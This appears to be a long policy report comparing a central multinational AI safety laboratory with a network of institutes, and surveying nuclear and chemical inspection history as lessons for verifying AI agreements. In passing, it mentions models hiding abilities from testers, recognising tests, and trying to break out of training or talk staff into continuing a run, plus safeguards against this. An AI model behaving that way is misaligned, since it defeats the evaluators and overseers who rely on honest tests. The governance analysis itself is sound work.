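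Once open, the central laboratory can change direction much faster than a network. If a new model starts hiding its abilities from testers, the director can assign forty people to the problem the next morning. A network's coordinator has to ask five institutes, each with its own minister and annual plan. Oppenheimer could reorganise Los Alamos around a new bomb design within weeks because everyone there worked for him.

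The strongest argument for one site is that people with different expertise can talk in person. Interpretability researchers, security engineers and people who train models notice different things, and someone who overhears a problem at lunch may solve it that afternoon. Vetted researchers in different countries can't discuss a secret result over an ordinary video call.

But if everyone works for one director, one person's mistake can affect all the research. Juijn and colleagues complain that AI companies copy each other's strategies, and they want three to ten programmes to pursue neglected ideas. Yet the leaders of their proposed institution would divide the computing power among those programmes, so an idea the leaders dislike would get very little. In a network, a researcher whose proposal is rejected in Paris can apply in Tokyo. Since nobody knows which safety methods will work on much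 more capable models, this seems to be the best scientific reason to keep several institutions.

In a network, this variety comes with duplicated work. In a white paper based on anonymous contributions from people who conduct and support safety research, the Paris Peace Forum (2026) calls investment in the field fragmented and wants funders to direct it to the questions policymakers most need answered. Funders could reduce duplication by sharing a list of who is working on what, which wouldn't require anyone to move. But the list would leave out secret projects, which are often the most expensive to repeat.

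Some repetition is valuable too. The institutes' joint tests showed that small differences in method can change a result, which a single laboratory using one method might never have noticed. A central laboratory can get the same benefit by having two teams work separately on the same question, but a director with a tight budget will be tempted to cut the second team.

### One rich target or several ways in

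AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a powerful state might attack a single national AI project. Hackers would attack the network while recruiters approached employees at every level. Other agents would tamper with equipment before it arrived, and specialists would study the building's electricity use and radio emissions for clues about the model. The campaign could last for years. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, thinks such a project would need SL5, the highest security level, if a state like China were trying to build the same thing.

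A single central site is an obvious target, but every site in a network that holds a copy of the model's weights is just as valuable to spies. If five national institutes each hold the newest model, attackers can choose the one with the weakest security.

Suppose each of the five sites has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one site loses them is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single laboratory would be safer unless its risk were nearly five times that of each smaller site, and it could spend the whole security budget on one building. By this calculation, the network is safer only if it keeps fewer copies than it has members.

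Spreading the work across several sites protects it against fire, power cuts and sabotage. But for model weights, founders can get most of this protection by keeping an encrypted backup in another country and splitting the key among the members.

Dividing secrets among a network's institutes works better than copying them to each one. Brundage wants his coalition to try this compartmentalisation, which happens naturally when institutes study different things. He worries that too much compartmentalisation would damage trust and make the work harder to check.

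Under Belfield's plan, the project could let members use its model through an API or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Sending the weights is quicker for users and gives members more independence, but it replaces one guarded copy with many, so a central design can easily lose its advantage.

### When a member leaves, and who has the power

If a country leaves a central laboratory, the remaining members lose its money and probably some of its researchers. If that country is the host, they may also lose the building and computers. In a network, the remaining institutes keep working in their own buildings under their own laws. This is the strongest political argument for a network, especially for governments that watched Britain lose early access to American models in 2026.

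Neither a central site nor a network helps much if the United States leaves, since its companies develop most of the models. Belfield thinks allies could respond by withholding what America needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines, or even by starting a project without it. He calls this very much a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence.

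A central project also concentrates power. This matters a great deal if the laboratory trains the world's most capable model, but little if it only tests models and so has nothing to deploy. The extreme case is the consortium proposed in Conjecture's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which would be the world's only advanced AI facility. Belfield's project could end up close to that, since he admits it might reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. He adds that power over frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies.

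Brundage proposes separating where the technology is from who controls it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for the models' behaviour, and the riskiest decisions would need approval from more people. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions. He warns that a country with its own secret project could use its vote to slow everyone else down.

These rules would help while everyone obeyed them, but they couldn't stop a host government from seizing the data centre. Belfield relies instead on allies noticing misuse and threatening to leave. That threat is weak once the model exists and the host no longer needs its allies.

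### Safeguards inside a central project

Someone inside a central project may be the first to see that a model is dangerous. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safeguards that would help that person stop the work. She assumes that the American government alone runs the project, and takes no position on whether it should exist.

| Safeguard | In one project | In a network |
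|---|---|---|
| Reports of danger | Technical teams report at regular intervals, when computing power grows by a set amount and when a listed ability appears | Each member can require reports, but secrecy laws may keep them at home |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can halt training | Members can halt only their own work |
| Independent board | Technical experts approve or refuse risky steps | No common board unless a treaty creates one |
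| Audit and risk estimates | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Members audit themselves or exchange auditors |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks rivals and plans for theft, threats of war and attempted coups | Each government makes its own plans |
| Verification research | A team outside the secure project studies how to check treaties | Little is lost, because this work suits several countries |
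| Limits on automated research | The board decides how much AI systems may do and how far they may speed up the work | The member with the loosest limits may set the pace |

The pause is the most unusual of these. A junior engineer who thinks a model is trying to break out of its training environment tells one designated person, who stops the run. That person has no contact with the model, so the model can't persuade them to let the run continue. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If those teams find the concern credible, it goes to the board and a senior official within a few more hours, and the board decides whether to continue the run.

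Hastings-Woodhouse borrows this idea from Toyota, where any worker on a production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Because a saboteur could also stop work this way, she proposes that longer pauses need more senior approval. In a multinational laboratory, the saboteur might be working for a member state, so the founders should also record who asks for each pause and why.

The technical team would also have to present a safety case to the board before training starts, after its main stage, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets new permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe. The team could continue only if well over half of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

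She thinks the main advantage of a central project is that it can apply a single set of limits. Companies have a reason to weaken their limits when a competitor is ahead, and Anthropic's policy at the time explicitly allowed for this. The advantage shrinks if other frontier projects exist outside the central one, as they would under most of these proposals.

A network could adopt more of these safeguards than the existing one has. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development when its audits find unacceptable risks. That would give the network something close to a common board. Governments would find such a treaty much harder to accept than the present voluntary arrangement.

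Emergency messages are easier to share across a network. Hastings-Woodhouse uses CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, as a model. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Five governments could set up a similar channel without sharing a building.

Her plan's largest gap for a joint laboratory is legal. She relies on Congress to give the board its authority and on the president to order an immediate halt. A laboratory with five members has no congress or president, so its founding agreement would have to create both powers and require the host government to respect them.

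### The same 200 researchers, arranged two ways

Suppose five countries of equal size can pay for 200 researchers and 10,000 chips. If each researcher costs €500,000 a year, as Juijn and colleagues assume, the researchers cost €100 million a year, or €20 million per country. The countries can put everyone in one laboratory, or each can keep 40 researchers and 2,000 chips.

The laboratory takes 24 months to open, and its researchers then lose 10% of their time to meetings and security rules. The network starts after six months, but its researchers lose 15% of their time to coordination, and 20% of the remaining work repeats another institute's work. The laboratory therefore produces 200 × 0.9 = 180 useful researcher-years per year, and the network produces 200 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 136.

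In an example with invented figures, one of five countries sharing a laboratory leaves after three years, taking 40 researchers and a fifth of the budget. If that country hosts the laboratory, the other four need 18 months to find and equip a new building.

| Useful researcher-years in the first five years | One laboratory | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 540 | 612 |
| A member other than the host leaves | 468 | 558 |
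| The host leaves | 252 | No host, so 558 at worst |

The network is ahead over five years because it starts 18 months earlier. The laboratory overtakes it after about six years and eight months if nobody leaves. If the founders could open the laboratory in less than about 19 months, it would overtake the network within five years, so an interim agreement and a borrowed building might matter more than the laboratory's design.

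The table treats all research as equal, which understates the laboratory's advantage in large experiments. Suppose an experiment would take ten days on all 10,000 of the laboratory's chips. On one of the network's national clusters, it would take 50 days, if the model fits there. The network could also link its five clusters. Belfield cites a test in which training a small model across separate sites took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, and at that rate the experiment would take 17 to 23 days. The slowdown may be quite different for large models, and linking the clusters would mean sending the model's weights to all five countries.

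A network with a shared secure facility avoids some of these problems. Suppose the institutes start after six months, and 50 researchers move into the shared facility when it opens in month 24. If those 50 work as efficiently as the laboratory's staff, the total over five years is 645 researcher-years. This figure makes the mixed design look better than it is because it leaves out the cost of running the facility alongside five institutes. But the design still benefits from starting early, and only one site needs the strictest guards.

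For the five governments worried about one dangerous model, this mixed structure looks best. Most of their researchers can work at home on public models, and the few who need the weights can travel to the facility. If the facility is a guarded room at the developer's data centre, the weights don't have to be moved. The developer's home government would then be the host and could deny the others access, so the other four should keep enough staff and chips at home to continue without the facility. A central design would make much more sense if the governments wanted to train frontier models themselves, because they would need one large cluster and a team that works together every day.

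## Setting up inspection and verification

Somebody has to inspect a joint AI laboratory, which might train a bigger model than its agreement allows or let one country's researchers fill the guarded room. Checking what the members and their companies do elsewhere is a separate job that may also be necessary, for example to find out whether one of the five governments is secretly training a model it promised not to build.

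### Two jobs for two kinds of inspector

Because the members jointly control the building where an internal auditor works, the founding agreement can give the auditor access to every log and meeting, private interviews with staff and the power to suspend an experiment. Perhaps ten people could do the auditing for a laboratory with fifty researchers. Most would be security engineers and accountants, with one or two AI researchers who can tell whether an experiment matches its description. They should report to the governing board, because auditors will tend to report favorably on a director who can end their contracts.

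External inspectors need a treaty, national laws that oblige companies to let them in, visas that the host country can't refuse at the last minute, and immunity from arrest. They also need to understand chips, data-centre wiring and company accounts, and they need a lot of support. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, has about 200 inspectors in a staff of roughly 2,560, according to Trevor Findlay's chapter in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024).

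Keeping external inspection separate from research helps the scientists keep developers' trust, but inspectors who do no research may not recognise what they see. For this reason, the designers of the first nuclear inspectorate wanted one organisation to do the research, own the plants and carry out the inspections.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 a US government committee asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would have a monopoly on most of the dangerous work.

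Inspection would have been much easier if only the Authority could own uranium plants. Any plant in national hands would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to judge whether each one served power stations or bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan, the consultants also thought that a body that only enforced the rules would not know enough to spot new threats. The Spectator (1946) agreed that inspectors "would not always know what to look for".

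President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added a demand for "immediate and certain" punishment of violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to veto. Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*.

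The Soviet Union objected to the veto clause and to the order of the steps. As Gosling describes, the United States would give up its bombs in stages, after controls were in place. Inspectors could therefore visit Soviet mines and factories for years while the United States kept its weapons. On 19 June, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss how to check the ban afterwards. Under that order, the United States would disarm before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own bombs.

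The Soviet position softened a little in November, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but he wanted them inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's proposals on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*). The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

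Better terms would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. American officials never considered changing the staged transition.

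*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will reject any plan that locks in one country's lead. In an AI agreement, too, the country with the best models will want inspectors in place before it slows down, and everyone else will want it to slow down first. Negotiators could reduce this problem by dividing the transition into small matched steps, such as opening one American and one Chinese data centre to inspectors on the same day. They can't remove it, because the leader still has more to lose at each step.

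### The IAEA's forty-year wait for stronger powers

President Eisenhower made a much more modest proposal to the UN on 8 December 1953. An international agency would collect nuclear material from advanced countries and supply it to others for medicine, farming and electricity. No country would have to give up its bombs or its veto. After secret talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, a small group of states drafted a statute in Washington. A conference at UN headquarters approved the statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, nearly 44 months after the speech.

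The new agency had little to inspect. The supply scheme was never widely used, partly because the Americans and then the Soviets supplied friendly countries directly. Inspection, which the agency calls "safeguards", was voluntary. Japan accepted the first safeguards in 1959, on a small amount of uranium for a research reactor. The agency's board adopted its first general rules in 1961, which covered only small reactors.

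Safeguards work rather like bookkeeping. If a plant declares 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, either a measurement is wrong or eight kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons when it entered into force in 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech. The five official nuclear powers could still choose whether to accept safeguards, and other countries have resented this ever since.

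The bookkeeping had a serious weakness, because inspectors mostly checked what a government had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and the agency regularly inspected its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in undeclared buildings, including some at Tuwaitha itself. The world learned how far they had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors much more information and lets them visit undeclared places and take samples there. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting. The protocol is voluntary, but most countries have accepted it. Findlay lists Iran, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Brazil and Argentina among the countries that had not concluded a protocol by 2024.

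The agency therefore got the power to search for hidden work forty years after its founding, following a scandal, and only in countries that agreed to it. Founders of an AI inspectorate who think they will need this power should put it in the first agreement, even if a few potential members stay out as a result.

Even good inspectors can only give governments facts to argue from, and have no power over what governments do next. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in violation and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions followed, and Iran later agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for having them lifted. The United States left the deal in 2018, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

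### Why Iraq took weeks and chemical weapons took years

How quickly governments can set up an inspectorate depends on how much the inspected country can refuse, how much work the founders do beforehand, and whether they can borrow staff.

| Inspectorate | Starting point | Legal basis takes effect | First inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | Early 1960s |
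| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Treaty opens for signature, January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 |
| UN inspections in Iraq | Security Council resolution, April 1991 | April 1991 | May 1991 |

(The chemical weapons figure flatters the negotiators, who had already spent more than a decade on the treaty before anyone could sign it.)

Iraq had just lost a war, so it couldn't bargain over the terms. In a resolution on 3 April 1991, the Security Council made lifting sanctions conditional on Iraq giving up its most dangerous weapons. The resolution put the IAEA in charge of nuclear disarmament and created a Special Commission to handle chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The first nuclear team began work about six weeks later, and the commission's first chemical team followed in June.

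The organisers saved months by using inspectors the IAEA already had and weapons experts whom governments lent to the commission. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying equipment that Iraqi soldiers were trying to move out of sight, and the soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment was for electromagnetic enrichment, the method that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Most Western analysts had not expected anyone to use such an old method, but people who knew it could recognise the equipment. Lilienthal's group had been right that inspectors need real technical knowledge.

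However, borrowed staff have two employers. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. These reports ruined what was left of the commission's reputation for impartiality. Coercion had also stopped working by then. Iraq had repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country.

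The OPCW's founders could not impose inspections on a defeated country, so they relied on preparation. From 1993 to 1997, a preparatory commission in The Hague wrote inspection procedures, bought equipment and trained inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and then another 180 days before it took effect. The commission couldn't speed up ratification, but its work allowed the first inspections to begin within weeks of entry into force rather than a year or two later.

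Preparation is much less useful if the treaty never takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by every country on a list that includes North Korea, India and Pakistan. It still hasn't taken effect, so its organisation remains "provisional" and can't carry out on-site inspections. An AI treaty without the United States or China would be nearly worthless, so its founders can't just require a certain number of ratifications from any countries, as the chemical treaty did. They could adapt the IAEA's statute, which needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from a list of five important nuclear countries.

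Nobody is likely to impose AI inspections on a great power by force. Founders can still train inspectors during negotiations and borrow testers from national AI safety institutes. They should limit how many inspectors any one government lends and forbid inspectors to report privately to their own governments. The ban on private reporting is hard to enforce, but without it host governments will assume that the inspectors are spies.

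### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

Managed access is a set of rules that let inspectors answer one question about a site while its owner hides everything else. The chemical weapons treaty sets out these rules in detail because inspections could otherwise expose trade secrets at legal medicine factories or military secrets at bases.

Any member of that treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors pick rooms at random instead of opening all of them. If it bars them from a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing illegal is inside. No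 government seems to have used the procedure yet, so nobody knows how well it would work in a real dispute.

Suppose the owner of a data centre with 1,000 racks of AI chips declares that the chips only run existing models for customers. Inspectors suspect that some racks are training a new model. The owner covers the screens and hides customers' names. The inspectors choose 60 racks at random. A sealed computer repeats a small part of each chosen rack's declared work, compares the results, and shows the inspectors only "match" or "no match".

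If 5% of the racks are used for cheating, a random sample of 60 racks has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. A sample of 20 would have a 64% chance. Sampling gives inspectors nearly all the information they need while protecting nearly all of the owner's secrets.

The method depends on records of past work that the owner can't alter. Without them, the owner could stop secret training and delete the model before inspectors reach the site. A chemical factory is harder to clean, because traces of a nerve agent can remain in pipes and soil long after production stops. Occasional visits are therefore not enough for AI inspectors, who need sealed recording devices in place before they become suspicious.

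### What inspectors can check in AI

The best evidence about AI comes from physical equipment. Inspectors could combine four kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who could train a large model | Small clusters are easy to hide |
| Power, heat and network traffic | Whether a site is busy, and sometimes whether it is training or running models | Different work can look alike from outside |
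| Training code, data and logs | How a declared model was made | The owner may leave out a secret one |
| Model tests | Dangerous abilities that testers manage to bring out | A model may hide abilities or recognise the test |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate how easily inspectors could find AI chips. A data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

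New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

Smugglers can also divert chips after they leave the factory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and similar chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, that would buy roughly 5,000 chips. One network could therefore have filled a data centre smaller than the ones intelligence agencies can probably find.

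Checking what happens inside a known data centre is harder than checking where it is. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could allow only slow cables in buildings that are supposed to run existing models. They could also install cameras and seals, which are already familiar inspection tools. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide.

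Future chips might report on their own use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that can withstand tampering by a capable government. Until then, they want either inspectors on site or the chips switched off. Gomes also favours checks built into chips, but accepts that millions of older chips without them will remain in use.

Inspectors may remain unable to detect some activities. If a developer puts a model's weights online, anyone can copy them, and no inspector can count the copies. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, removed much of a model's safety training. That takes far too little computing power for an outside inspector to notice. A few researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers are nearly as hard to find.

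Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a running model is being used for. Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent in August 2025 because they thought existing models couldn't yet contribute much to building superintelligence. That is much harder to believe now that models write most of the leading developers' code and do a growing share of their research. If inspectors monitored only training, they would miss a data centre full of permitted models searching for better training methods.

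### The November 2025 draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task. Scher and colleagues at the institute wrote a complete draft treaty to show how a halt could work. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and an international technical body would coordinate inspections.

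The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations a computer does. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than some well-known models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, and would then update the register every 90 days.

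The sixteen-chip limit fits well with the FLOP limits. Running efficiently, sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so a hobbyist could cross the lower limit without telling anyone. Reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ would take about two years. At the same efficiency, the 5,000 chips from the smuggling case would reach it in less than two and a half days, so the chip limit works only if inspectors find nearly all the large groups of chips.

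For a training run that needs permission, the developer would submit its code and data for review on site. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing before training began, and they could not take data or storage devices out of the building. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model began showing worrying abilities, and could test the model afterwards without giving other governments access to it.

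The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues admit this is normally a bad idea, but a limit on computing alone would be useless within a few years, because better methods keep reducing the computing a model needs. The estimate they cite is a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and somebody with sixteen chips could train it in nine days.

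Governments would therefore ban or control work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Medical and other specialised AI could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top developers have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this oversight more feasible. Governments would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. But someone who has an important idea at home and tells nobody would escape all these checks.

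Under the draft, a joint safety laboratory could invent the new ways to monitor chips and test models that the technical body would need. It could also keep studying existing models. But a safety method that made models much more capable might count as forbidden research, and the laboratory would need special permission to train any model above the limit.

The weakest part of the draft is its challenge inspections. A government would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, and could face up to twenty of these inspections a year. But every inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council that at first has two members, the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers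 to rely on their own spies as well, which would not help the smaller members.

The veto may be necessary to get both powers to join. Findlay advises AI negotiators against giving any single member a veto, and the IAEA's board works without one. The draft could at least follow the chemical treaty for inspections and keep the veto only for changes to the rules.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

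Critics of an "IAEA for AI" usually point out that uranium is a rare, heavy, radioactive material with few uses, while AI is software that almost every industry wants. AI also changes faster than treaties do, private companies lead its development, and governments don't agree about its danger the way they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz finds these objections in the literature and accepts most of them, but argues that a comparison can still be useful if negotiators learn from it what won't work, as they can from the Baruch Plan.

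The objection about software is the strongest, and supporters of inspection have partly answered it by proposing to track chips instead. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so governments can track them somewhat as they track uranium. In Hatz's review, Baker argues that this could make checking AI about as manageable as nuclear inspection, if governments develop the tools in time. However, Sastry and colleagues note that chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. Anyone can also download some AI models, a problem nuclear inspectors never had.

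The role of companies is one difference that founders can influence. Findlay thinks the IAEA made a mistake by keeping the nuclear industry at a distance, and he wants AI companies involved from the start. Microsoft, which published his chapter, would benefit from this advice, but it still seems right. Inspectors will need the companies' engineers to explain how the data centres work, but they don't need to give the companies a vote on the results.

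A more basic doubt is whether great powers would agree at all. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology they couldn't easily replace. Countries gave up chemical weapons partly because they had other weapons that worked better. If AI gives armies a decisive advantage, they will have nothing comparable to replace it with.

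Scher and colleagues would answer that superintelligence is no use as a weapon if nobody can control it, so each power has a selfish reason to stop and to make sure the other does too. This argument works only if leaders in Washington and Beijing believe the danger is real, and the researchers concede that in 2025 those leaders were not worried enough to agree to a halt.

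## Including rival states: the Soviet Union, Russia and China

A government can share safety research with a rival long before it will let that rival inspect its data centres. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions, although each country had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. In 1994 the United States, Europe and Japan began paying Russian weapons scientists to do civilian research.

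### What rivals gain and what they fear

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of an AI race between the United States and China. One country could overtake the other, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. The last danger gives rivals a selfish reason to share safety research. If a Chinese developer lost control of a model that is very good at hacking, the model could reach American hospitals through the internet. The United States would therefore benefit if the developer had used the best American containment methods.

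The most obvious fear is espionage. Former American officials support AI safety talks partly because the talks would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may win support in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to avoid the talks.

Each side may also fear that sharing safety methods will speed up its rival. Some of these methods make models better products, so the leading country could lose some of its lead by sharing them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large that lead should be. Nobody had a clear answer, although evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind American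 ones. If officials never consider the lead large enough, they will treat almost any shared method as a loss.

False assurance is a less obvious danger. Suppose the United States gives China a test of whether a model will help hackers, and China reports that its best model passed. The model may have recognised the test, or the Chinese army may be using a different model. If American officials relax their defences because of the result, the United States is worse off than if it had never shared the test.

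### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A treaty negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007) that the delegation left the choice of limit to the two leaders, expecting something between 100 and 300 kilotons.

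The treaty took more than sixteen years to enter into force, mainly because the two governments disagreed about how to check compliance. The Reagan administration said several Soviet tests had probably broken the limit. Its evidence came from seismometers, which record the waves an underground explosion sends through the earth.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from its magnitude, *m*, with a formula of the form *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀*Y*. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The cold, hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the hotter rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude at Semipalatinsk.

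Suppose *b* is 0.75 and an explosion registers 0.35 magnitude units higher at Semipalatinsk than it would in Nevada. The Nevada formula will then overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons will look like an illegal one of about 440. American officials corrected for the difference in rock, but they and outside seismologists disagreed about the size of the correction.

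The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, reviewed the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* in May 1988 and concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The administration still preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures the explosion from close by. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, while electronics at the surface continuously measure how much is left. A more powerful bomb crushes the cable faster.

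CORRTEX was accurate to within about 30%, but the host had to let foreigners set up equipment beside its bomb. The Soviet Union, which had resisted foreign inspection since the Baruch Plan of 1946, preferred seismometers. Some critics suspected the Reagan administration of insisting on CORRTEX to avoid any agreement that might lead to a complete test ban.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Formal talks on the problem opened in Geneva in November 1987. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats, and the two sides decided to try both methods on real explosions instead of continuing to argue about them. Each country would explode one bomb at its own test site while the other measured the explosion.

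American and Soviet teams visited each other's nuclear test sites in January 1988. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement at the Moscow summit on 31 May. The Americans exploded the first bomb, called Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviets exploded theirs at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each was supposed to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons.

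The first test therefore took place 78 days after the signing, and the second after 106 days. But much of the preparation came before the signing. The first explosion took place just over nine months after the Geneva talks opened, which is still very fast for two hostile superpowers. It helped that both already had test sites, bombs and experienced crews.

Negotiators designed the rules to let visitors measure the explosion without learning how the bomb worked. Electrical signals in the first instants after detonation carry clues about a weapon's design, and a cable near the bomb could pick them up, so the negotiators agreed on a list of permitted instruments and on devices to block those signals. The host could examine the visitors' equipment but didn't have to show them the inside of its bomb.

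Each country also gave the other data on five of its earlier tests and recordings from five of its seismic stations, so scientists could check the seismic formula against explosions of known size. Independent seismologists used distant recordings to estimate the yield of the Semipalatinsk explosion, and came within about 10% of the on-site measurements. This strongly supported the earlier view that seismometers were good enough.

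The two explosions showed how well the instruments worked on tests the host had announced, at sites it had chosen. They could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been legal, but the two sides had much less to argue about once they trusted the instruments more.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new verification protocol that used both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could take measurements near the bomb and record the explosion at seismic stations in the host country. The protocol also tightened the equipment rules by requiring visitors to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment and letting the host choose which one they used. A visitor who wanted to hide a spying device would have had to put it in both sets, and the host could inspect the spare.

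The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success for the ratification. The experiment did remove the main technical excuse for delay, but much better relations between the two countries probably helped too. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

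The experiment also introduced the two countries' weapons scientists to each other. They went on to work together in the 1990s, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* describes.

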